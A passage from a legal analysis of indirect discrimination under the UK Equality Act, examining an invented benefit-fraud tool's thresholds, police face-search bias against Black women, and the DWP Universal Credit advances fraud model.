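The first increase spares 247 honest people, 95 of them in group B, and lets 50 more frauds through. It halves the false positive rate in B and reduces the ratio between the groups' rates from 2 to about 1.7. The second increase also lets 50 more frauds through, but it spares only 95 honest people, 19 of them in B, and the ratio returns to 2.

At £600 for an average fraudulent payment, each increase costs £30,000. That is about £121 for each honest person spared by the first increase and £316 for each spared by the second. If we count only the people spared in group B, the figures are about £316 and £1,579. The true cost of the first increase may be lower, because officials would have 297 fewer files to read and could clear the rest faster. It would also be lower if their ordinary checks caught some of the 50 frauds.

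These figures show that the higher threshold is less discriminatory but serves the aim less well. A court would still have to judge whether the body should pay £121 to save an honest person from a week or more without money. If a flag stops someone's only income, the court could well decide that the body should pay, and that the current threshold is not proportionate. The case for the highest threshold is much weaker. Police chiefs faced a similar choice when they raised the threshold for a national face search and then reversed the change.

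### Better data or a different target

Raising the threshold protects honest people but misses some fraud, while better data can sometimes protect them without missing more. Suppose the tool makes more mistakes in group B because its members have patchier work histories, and adding tax records would reduce the number of honest people flagged there from 190 to 114. If the tool still caught 400 frauds and made no more mistakes in group A, the body could object only to the cost, the delay or the loss of privacy. Black and colleagues argue that companies should at least make any improvement whose cost is covered by the gains from greater accuracy. The body would have to collect the records for everyone, because demanding extra documents only from group B would create a new disadvantage.

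Changing what the model predicts can also help, often without new data. Black and colleagues cite research on American tax audits in which models had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.

Changing what a model predicts can make it harder to say whether the alternative is as good. Suppose a model that predicts the amount of fraud would catch 320 frauds worth £260,000, while the current tool catches 400 worth £240,000. The new model is better if the aim is to protect public money, but worse if the aim is to stop as many fraudsters as possible. Black and colleagues warn that a company can rule out almost every rival model by adding requirements to its definition of good performance. They would require the company to justify that definition, and a British court could do the same when it examines the aim.

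### Separate thresholds for each group

The body could equalise the false positive rates by leaving the threshold at 70 in group A and raising it to 76 in group B. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists such thresholds among the alternatives a deployer must consider. But separate thresholds carry a serious legal risk in Britain. An honest woman in group A who scores 73 would have her payment held up, while a woman in group B with the same score would not. If the groups differ in ethnic origin, that looks like direct race discrimination.

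A good motive would not help the body. In the JFS admissions case, which Sargeant and Magnusson quote, Lady Hale said that however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". The body might argue that the two women are not in the same position because a score of 73 means a lower risk of fraud in B than in A. But a real difference in risk did not make insurers' sex-based premiums lawful.

Whether a deployer can lawfully set separate thresholds for different groups depends on the protected characteristic. Under section 13, a deployer can try to justify separate thresholds for different age groups, and treating disabled people more favourably is not discrimination against people who are not disabled. Race and sex have no such general exception.

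The main possible defence is positive action under section 158. It applies if an organisation reasonably thinks that people who share a characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs, or take part in an activity at a disproportionately low rate. The organisation may then take proportionate steps to reduce the disadvantage, meet the needs or encourage participation. The EHRC notes in its services code that this can involve treating groups differently. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court allowed a housing charity in Hackney to reserve its homes for Orthodox Jewish families, partly on the basis of section 158.

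The public body could use its audit to show why it thought group B was at a disadvantage. It could add that raising B's threshold leaves nobody in group A worse off than before. It would be harder to show that separate thresholds are proportionate, because the body's own tool causes the disadvantage, and better data or a higher threshold for everyone might reduce it without sorting people by race. A court could reasonably say that the body should try those first. Section 158 also permits positive action without requiring it, so a claimant would find it hard to argue that the body *had* to set separate thresholds.

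The scope is narrower still in hiring, where section 159 allows an employer to prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if the candidates are equally qualified and the employer does not do this as a general policy. A lower pass mark for one ethnic group would almost certainly break this rule.

There is also a practical obstacle, because the tool would have to know each person's ethnic origin when it scored them, and data protection law treats this information as especially sensitive. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows fully automated decisions but keeps tighter restrictions on those that rely on such information.

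### Human review as an alternative

The body could keep the model but have officials read each flagged file before holding up a payment. They might clear most honest people this way, but that would not automatically close the gap between the groups. If they cleared 80% of the honest people flagged in each group, 76 would remain in A and 38 in B. The harm would fall by four fifths, which matters for proportionality, but honest people in B would still be twice as likely to have their payments held up. To equalise the rates, officials would have to clear a larger share of the honest people flagged in B than in A.

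A body with too few officials to review every case might send them only the uncertain ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* analyses two ways to do this under the Equality Act, using hypothetical examples about loans and reoffending. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when a model gives one outcome a probability of 100% and 1 when it gives two outcomes 50% each. A 5% chance of default has an entropy of about 0.29, and a 30% chance about 0.88. If a lender set the threshold at 0.8, only the applicant with a 30% chance of default would count as uncertain.

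In what Sargeant and colleagues call selective abstention, the system withholds uncertain predictions and a person decides those cases without help. In selective friction, the person sees every prediction, but uncertain ones come with a yellow warning flag.

Selective abstention and selective friction both use a neutral rule that may have unequal effects, because models tend to be less certain about groups for which data is scarce or poor. Under selective abstention, people in these groups would more often face a slower decision that depends on which official they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be a particular disadvantage under section 19, and that a deployer who could correct the model or use warnings instead would struggle to justify it. They prefer selective friction because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer keeps potentially useful information.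 But their argument is a legal one, and they accept that nobody knows whether warnings lead to better decisions.

Researchers have found that people often follow a model's advice when it is wrong, and that adding an explanation makes them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it is correct. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that reports from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, must carry five written warnings, but critics doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical.

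Reviewers who disagree with a model may not improve on it either. Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most decision-makers' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. Sargeant and colleagues describe these decision-makers as lenders, but they were American judges deciding on bail. A small minority of the judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, but there is no established way to identify such people in advance.

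These findings may be too pessimistic for a fraud check. A judge deciding on bail has to predict something that has not happened yet, while an official can phone an employer or ask for a bank statement. But officials lose this advantage if they have only two minutes per file. A body that relies on human review should therefore record how often officials clear honest people in each group, how long this takes, and why they agree or disagree with the tool.

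### No model at all

Sargeant and Magnusson point out that the best alternative to an algorithm may not be another algorithm. The simplest replacement for the fraud tool would be to check claims at random. If officials picked 970 people this way, they would examine 9.7% of each group, so there would be no gap between the groups to justify.

But they would catch only about 49 frauds instead of 400. If the body still held up payments during the checks, it would delay payments to about 737 honest people in A, almost twice the current 380, and 184 in B, barely fewer than the current 190. A court is unlikely to find that the body had to abandon its tool for this alternative. Paying people while officials check their claims is a much stronger alternative, with or without a model, unless the body can show that it would seldom get the money back.

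## Could the police justify a face search that errs more often on Black women?

The fraud tool is invented, but the police use a real system that raises the same problem. Officers across the UK search the Police National Database to compare a suspect's face with more than 19 million photographs taken in police custody. In tests, the software returned the wrong person far more often for Black women's faces than for white people's.

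No reported judgment has decided whether this disparity is unlawful. The leading cases, *Bridges* (2020) and *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), concerned live cameras in public places. For now, any answer has to come from applying section 19 to the published evidence.

### How a search works

An officer uploads a still image of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software scores how closely each custody photograph resembles it and lists the best matches. One setting caps the number of photographs listed, and another, the threshold, sets the minimum score for inclusion. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, police run about 25,000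 searches a month and treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

The police added face searching to the database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021. They use software from Cognitec. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches after the upgrade, but also more false positives for women than for men. Wilding and Milmo found in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of the people in the photographs have never been charged with anything.

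### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that, like the Corsight one, used 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. Scientists ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the database and counted how often the software found it. They ran another 3,914 searches without that photograph, so any match had to be a stranger. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned a match.

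With no threshold, the top match was correct in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, the software always returns someone, even if the suspect has never been in custody. The table shows the results with a threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
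| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At 0.80 the rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, but it was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 1,000. The rate also varied by age. It was 0.1% for people aged 42 or over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger groups.

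Newspapers reported that the software made almost 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the 0.1% rate for white women reflects only about one search that produced a false match. The rate for Black women is better established. Allowing for chance, the true rate under these test conditions is probably between 5% and 15%.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold officers use. According to the Home Office summary, the chance of finding the right person is over 99% at "the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's results, the software did that well only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that officers use a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for Black women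 who were not in the database returned someone else.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the one used in the test, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well lit, while a CCTV frame may be blurred or taken from above. False matches are therefore likely to be more common at any threshold than in the table, and the gap between groups could be wider or narrower.

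### Whose risk should a court compare?

A false match harms the woman in the custody photograph, not the unidentified suspect in the CCTV image, because she may be questioned about a crime she had no part in. She would be the claimant, and the provision, criterion or practice (PCP) would be searching the database at the current threshold. She would probably need to show more than that her photograph appeared on a list of possible matches. A court might well find no disadvantage if an operator looked at the photograph and rejected it, but being questioned or arrested clearly is one.

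Section 19 refers to a single protected characteristic, so the safest course for a Black woman would be to claim race and sex discrimination separately.

The published rates show how often a search goes wrong for each group of suspects, so they do not quite measure her risk. She needs to know how often it goes wrong for people in the database, which also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory examined this using national arrest figures as a guide to who the suspects might be. On those figures, about 1% of suspects would be Black women and 69% would be white men.

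At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the strangers whom the software ranked first, nine times their share of the suspects, while white men made up 29%. The test database held equal numbers of photographs from each group, so a Black woman's photograph came up wrongly about a third as often as a white man's. The software was much worse at telling Black women apart, but white men's photographs came up more often because far more of the suspects resembled them. White people's photographs as a whole also came up more often than Black people's.

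At 0.80 the order reverses. In 100,000 searches with the same mix of suspects, none of whom is in the database, about 1,000 would be for Black women and 13,300 for white women. At the test's rates, about 100 of the searches for Black women would return a stranger, compared with 13 of those for white women. Most false matches share the suspect's sex and ethnic group, so a Black woman's photograph would come up wrongly seven or eight times as often as a white woman's. Asian men would be even more exposed than Black women, with about 380 false matches. Men in general would be more exposed than women because the police search for them far more often, which makes the claimant's sex claim much weaker than her race claim.

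The claimant could object that the mix of suspects is irrelevant. Section 23 requires the court to compare people in similar circumstances, and when the police compare her with a suspect of her own sex and ethnic group, she runs a far greater risk of a false match than a white woman compared with a white female suspect. The police could answer that *Naeem* puts everyone affected by the PCP in the pool, so the court should count false matches per person in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, her race claim would probably succeed at this stage whichever comparison the court used, but at 0.70 the police would have a serious answer. A lower threshold would strengthen their position here even though it would expose more people in every group to false matches.

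### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier stage of the laboratory's work. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". According to NPCC documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14% after the threshold was raised. In the documents, the NPCC accepted that the change had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but described the search as "a once effective tactic" that now produced results of limited benefit. The police chiefs' lead for the database later defended the reversal as a way to protect the public, DESIblitz reports.

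The public and the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not find out about the bias until December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO complains that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

Most claimants have to argue that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked, but here the police had already introduced one nationally. The police would have to persuade a court that it had failed, and their main published evidence is the fall from 56% to 14%.

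Those percentages count searches that returned at least one candidate, whether or not it was the right person, so they cannot show how many offenders the police failed to identify. The table below gives two invented sets of results for 10,000 searches. In both, the number that returned a candidate falls from 5,600 to 1,400.

| | Mostly false leads lost | Mostly real leads lost |
|---|---|---|
| Right person on the list, lower threshold | 1,500 | 4,500 |
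| Only strangers on the list, lower threshold | 4,100 | 1,100 |
| Right person on the list, higher threshold | 1,300 | 1,350 |
| Only strangers on the list, higher threshold | 100 | 50 |

In the first column, the police lose 200 correct identifications by raising the threshold but avoid 4,000 useless lists. In the second, they lose 3,150 correct identifications, and their complaints would be entirely reasonable.

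The laboratory's results look more like the first column. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the overall false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2% and lost only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches. But correct matches from poor CCTV images tend to score lower, so a higher threshold could exclude many more of them in practice.

The police could settle much of this with closed cases. They could take several thousand old searches where other evidence has since identified the offender, rerun each at both thresholds, and count how many offenders each threshold finds for each type of crime. They would also need to estimate how many of those offenders detectives would have caught anyway. For searches that returned the wrong people, they would need to know those people's sex and ethnic group, how often operators rejected the matches, and how many people were questioned or arrested. According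 to Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*, Scotland's biometrics commissioner has similarly recommended that Police Scotland collect better data on how effective its face searches are.

### The case for the police

Identifying people who commit serious crimes is a legitimate aim, and a search that usually finds the right person is rationally connected to it. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* describes a search that led to an identification within 10 minutes and an arrest within 24 hours, which allowed officers to protect the victim. It also describes a man who admitted to burgling 79 properties after police identified him through a search. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) reports that searches in South Wales identified suspects in minutes instead of about 14 days.

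These examples show why the police should have a face search, but not why they need the lower threshold. The burglar might have scored well above the higher threshold. A court that followed *Homer* would treat these as separate questions. It would not accept "more leads" as an aim in itself, because a lead to the wrong person wastes officers' time.

The police could more easily justify the lower threshold when the crime is grave and they have no other leads. In a murder investigation, detectives might reasonably look through 50 strangers' photographs to find one killer, provided they check carefully before approaching anyone. The harm to each stranger would be slight and the possible benefit very large.

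That argument depends on how well operators check the algorithm's suggestions. The Home Office says that officers never act on those suggestions alone, and according to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. If operators caught nearly every false match, the algorithm's errors would rarely affect anyone, and the police could ask the court to judge the whole process instead of the algorithm. The laboratory did not test how many false matches operators catch, because it left their decisions out of its evaluation.

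### How good are the human checks?

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services reported on these searches in November 2026 at the Home Office's request. Its findings weaken the police case considerably. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) recounts that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and some acted without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

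The inspectorate found that police did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore less reassuring, because a woman may never learn that a face search led officers to her door, and her force may have no record of it if she asks. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. Four leads of the APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, accepted in a statement (APCC, 2025) that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

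CaraComp gives the inspectorate's count as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Like the earlier percentages, the 74% figure doesn't measure how many matches were correct. Even if only one search in 1,000 led officers to question an innocent person, that would be about 290 people a year.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights and is unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. That is somewhat unfair to the forces, whose complaint was about catching offenders, not convenience. But the police must prove that the lower threshold caught enough additional offenders to justify the harm, and they have published nothing that does so.

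### Alternatives between the two thresholds

A court would not have to treat the choice as one between two national settings, as the NPCC did. Forces could use the higher threshold for shoplifting and the lower one for rape and murder. Or they could keep the lower threshold for every crime, but require a second operator and a supervisor to approve any match that scores between the two thresholds, and forbid officers to approach the person without independent evidence. The second option would preserve most of the extra leads. It would take more staff time, but only on the matches most likely to be wrong.

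The police could also use newer software. Their current version dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A claimant would ask why the Home Office had not installed an update after it learned of the bias in 2024. The police would have to give a reason, and there may be a good technical one, such as the difficulty of reprocessing 19 million photographs.

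On the published evidence, the police could probably justify the lower threshold for the most serious crimes if they enforced the checks, but they would struggle to justify using it for every search.

### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen a different algorithm, made by Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same volunteers. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

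The algorithm showed bias at some settings. When the scientists lowered the threshold until 5% of searches returned a stranger, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although differences between groups defined by both sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. When they raised the threshold until the software missed 5% of correct matches, it found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

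A threshold that avoids all errors may not exist in practice. With 19 million photographs to search, the best-scoring stranger will probably score higher than in the test, and with blurry images some correct matches will score lower. If some strangers then score higher than some correct matches, the police will again have to choose between missing offenders and returning strangers, though probably with far fewer errors than now. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test rightly claimed only that the algorithm *can* be used at settings with no significant variation between groups, and promised to monitor the service in use. Eleven months later, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described it as "highly accurate and without bias".

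The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it early in 2026 and expected it to be operational that year. In November 2026 it said forces could start rolling it out "from next year". By then, the police will have spent more than two years using software they knew was biased. Under *Naeem*, a court would ask whether they could have moved faster and whether they could have reduced the harm in the meantime. Even a tight timetable for the new system would not explain why they abandoned the higher threshold while they waited.

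### A new law for police facial recognition

The government announced plans to legislate on 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectorate reported that the existing law had not kept up with the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific statutory powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use facial recognition, and a single independent oversight body to replace several existing ones. The new body could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The law would also require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and the government would write a code of practice for all forces.

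None of this is in force. On 17 November the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026) but listed gaps, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the new body will have enough money. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework.

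The duty to test may matter less than it seems, because an independent test had already revealed the bias in 2024 and forces still went back to the lower threshold. The duty's effect will depend largely on whether the new law specifies what forces must do when a system fails a test, and whether they must publish the results.

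## Did the Department for Work and Pensions show that its fraud model was justified?

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published a full case for using a model that looks for fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Police chiefs have not published one for their lower threshold. In July 2025 the DWP concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model, a phrase close to the wording of section 19. It also released figures showing that the model sends some groups for checks much more often than others.

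### How the model works

New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment. *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026), by the child poverty charity CPAG, describes this wait as a major cause of debt and food bank use. People who cannot manage until then can ask for an advance of up to their estimated first payment and repay it later.

The model has scored these requests since May 2022. DWP said in a data protection assessment that it had trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be fraudulent or not. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that if a request scores above a threshold, the system pauses payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. It adds that caseworkers also receive some control requests, that they see neither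 the score nor any sign that the model was involved, and that their decisions are then used to train the model.

### The July 2025 assessment

DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but did not publish the results, because it thought publishing them would make the model less effective against fraud. It said only that they raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an 11-page internal analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee pressed DWP to be more open, and in July 2025 DWP published a new assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

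The assessment covers requests scored from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups on two measures. "Risking disparity" is a group's selection rate divided by that of the largest group. "Outcome disparity" is the same ratio for precision, the share of referrals that are correct. DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative referral rate | Relative precision | DWP's view |
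|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Needs action |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Needs action |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Needs action |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Needs action |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Good |
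| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Good |

The model was 2.80 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as people aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The figures for people aged 66 or over are based on just 0.1% of the data, because few people that age can get Universal Credit.

DWP regards a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps in the other results, but found "minimal concerns" of discrimination. Its reasons were that a person makes every decision, the median delay for legitimate requests is one day, the results for couples and ill people were good, and the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. DWP also appears to say that the model referred couples and ill people more often than others, but its own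 tables show the opposite.

The more exact figure for the model's advantage over random selection is 2.9, but DWP's description of the random sample, as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", is confusing. If half the sample came from each group, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group, and the model could be at most twice as good as random selection. DWP probably means that it sampled the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests. The calculations below assume this.

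All these figures describe the model before retraining. The journalist Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (April 2026) that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. On 3 September, the Public Accounts Committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which concerns such an assessment. If retraining has narrowed the gaps, it would help DWP defend the current model. It would not justify the old one, and might even suggest that a less discriminatory version had been available.

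### How often does the model refer honest people?

Neither of DWP's measures shows how likely an honest person is to have a payment paused. DWP did not publish the percentages behind its ratios, but the ratios are enough for a comparison.

Call the share of the comparison group that the model refers s, and its precision in that group q. The model then wrongly refers s × (1 − q) of the group. If R is the relative referral rate and r the relative precision, it refers R × s of the other group with a precision of r × q, so it wrongly refers R × s × (1 − rq). Dividing the second result by the first removes s:

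Relative share wrongly referred = R × (1 − rq)/(1 − q)

The table shows the result for three possible values of q.

| Group | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.44 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| Couples | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Reported an illness | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

For non-UK nationals, r is below 1, so (1 − rq)/(1 − q) is at least 1 and the result is at least 2.27. DWP called the precision for UK and non-UK nationals "equivalent", which is fair because the difference was not statistically significant. But if the same share of referrals is wrong in both groups and the model refers one group 2.27 times as often, it also wrongly refers that group 2.27 times as often.

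Although couples had a "good" result, the model wrongly refers them more often than single claimants if q is above about 21%. (Setting the formula equal to 1 gives q = 0.17/0.80.) DWP's other figures suggest that q could be close to 21%. DWP estimates that fraud and error made up at most £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of referrals would be correct for a model 2.9 times better than random selection. The figure for single claimants, q, would be slightly higher because couples bring the average down. If fraud was rarer, q would be lower, and below about 21% the model would wrongly refer couples less often than single claimants.

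Even then, "good" is too strong a word, because a couple's request that the model refers is probably less likely to be fraudulent than a request picked at random from all claimants (2.9 × 0.24 is about 0.7). The fact that the two ratios are both below 1 does not make the model's referrals of couples reliable. DWP's test is also too easy for the model to pass when applied to people aged 16 to 24. The model wrongly refers them more often than people aged 35 to 44 unless q is above about 66%.

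All these results depend on caseworkers' decisions being right. A referred claimant has to provide extra evidence. If an honest claimant cannot do so and the caseworker refuses the advance, DWP counts the referral as correct. If recent migrants have more trouble finding documents, this would make the model look more precise for non-UK nationals than it is. The mistaken refusal would also go back into the training data as an example of fraud.

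### Nationality is a protected characteristic

DWP did not treat the 2.27 figure as evidence about a protected characteristic. Its statistical annex states that nationality "is referenced in the Equality Act 2010 but it is not a protected characteristic". This is wrong, because the Act does protect nationality. It is not listed separately among the nine protected characteristics only because section 9(1) includes it in race. The National Audit Office repeated the mistake when it described the results.

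The error matters because DWP said that age was the only protected characteristic it could measure. Fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had given usable answers to DWP's optional equality questions, so DWP did not analyse sex, disability or ethnic origin. But it had data on nationality, so it had measured one form of race disparity without recognising it. DWP was right that relationship status and reported illness do not correspond exactly to the Act's definitions of marriage and disability.

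A non-UK national whose honest request was delayed by the model would therefore have a good initial case under section 19. The provision, criterion or practice would be the use of this model to score requests and pause those above the threshold. A court would probably accept that being referred 2.27 times as often is a particular disadvantage, provided it regarded the delay and the demand for evidence as more than trivial. Under *Essop*, the claimant would not have to explain why the referral rates differ.

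DWP could rely on the near-equal precision to justify the gap, since a flag seems about equally likely to be correct for both groups. The figures imply that the share of all advance requests refused by caseworkers after a referral was about 2.2 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. DWP warns against concluding that non-UK nationals commit more fraud, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and their requests can resemble those of honest people in a particular group. The warning is sensible, but it also means that honest foreign nationals may suffer because of fraud by people who only pretend to be like them.

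### Why leaving nationality out does not settle the matter

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) checks whether British public bodies respect the rights that citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway kept after Brexit. It looked into the advances model after hearing concerns about discrimination. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified evidence from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the matter in August 2026 without further action.

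If this is correct, it is a good answer to a claim that the model directly discriminates by counting foreign nationality against people, but not to a claim of indirect discrimination, which does not depend on whether the model receives anyone's nationality. The National Audit Office had already reported that age was the only protected characteristic the model used as an input, and the model still referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often.

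The IMA also concluded that the citizens it protects are at no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. Its classified evidence may support this, but the public figures do not, because they put all non-UK nationals in one group. The referral rate for Polish claimants, for example, could be close to the British rate while the rate for Nigerian or Indian claimants is far higher. The model might instead refer all foreign nationals about equally often, in which case the IMA's conclusion would be wrong. Either way, the IMA's review contains very little information about how the model treats claimants from outside Europe.

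Age needs separate discussion because the model does use it as an input. DWP says age can affect the value of an advance. Universal Credit pays a lower standard amount to people under 25, which might explain treating them differently, but not why a 60-year-old should look more suspicious than a 40-year-old. If a 60-year-old's age pushed their score above the threshold, they could claim direct discrimination, which DWP could try to justify because the law allows this for age. The published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from using age.

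### How much fraud does the model stop?

Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, and advances have attracted a lot of it. By the end of 2019 DWP had identified 97,780 suspected cases. It valued them at £98 million to £147 million, assuming an average of £1,000 or £1,500 per case.

Current losses are much less certain. The estimate for 2024–25 is between £0 and £60 million, including error. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs in a letter that the department has no programme of random checks to measure advances fraud and infers the level from wider statistics. The letter (Schofield, 2025, in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) gives a range of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22. The two ranges overlap too much to show how far fraud fell between those years.

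In its assessment, DWP says that the model "contributed to more than halving" the problem since the 2020 findings, but does not say how much it contributed. Schofield says the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers then rejected. That is at most about £710 per request. He says the model and the department's other controls together prevented much larger losses. DWP does not know what the model costs to run, because it cannot separate this from its other spending on data analytics.

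The ratio of 49.24 for the oldest claimants also gives a rough limit on how much fraud the model can find. The model cannot have referred more than 100% of these claimants, so it referred at most one in 49 people aged 35 to 44, or about 2%. That puts the rate for people aged 55 to 65 below 6%, and the rates for the younger groups lower still. Picking 6% of requests at random would catch about 6% of the fraud. A model 2.9 times as effective would catch about 17%, so this one probably misses at least five in six fraudulent requests.

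The model is still rationally connected to its aim, because it plainly finds fraud better than chance does. But a court weighing harm against benefit should count the roughly £1.6 million a year that the model saves, not the £60 million that fraud and error might cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project similarly told Trendall that the savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate.

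### How bad is a one-day delay?

If about 22% of the requests the model refers are fraudulent, it refers between three and four honest people for every fraudulent request and stops about £200 of fraud for each honest person it delays. If only half that share are fraudulent, it stops less than £90 per honest person delayed. A court might well accept either figure if the delay really is a single day. This is DWP's strongest argument. In the invented example of a fraud tool, honest claimants lost their income for a week or more, which is much harder to justify.

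But a median doesn't show how long the longest waits were. Suppose caseworkers approved 100 referred requests, paying 60 people the next day and the other 40 after three weeks. The median delay would still be one day. DWP gives no figure for the slowest payments and no breakdown by group, although people with foreign documents may well wait longer. The median also leaves out honest people whose requests caseworkers wrongly refused. They can appeal or ask again, but in the meantime they may have no money for food.

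DWP calls human decisions the "ultimate safeguard". Hiding the score from caseworkers is a good precaution because people often follow a model's advice when it is wrong, and it makes this review more credible than most. But the review cannot prevent the delay, because the system pauses payment before anyone reads the file. Honest people also still have to find evidence, a burden that the National Audit Office says falls disproportionately on the groups the model refers too often.

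### The alternatives DWP did not examine

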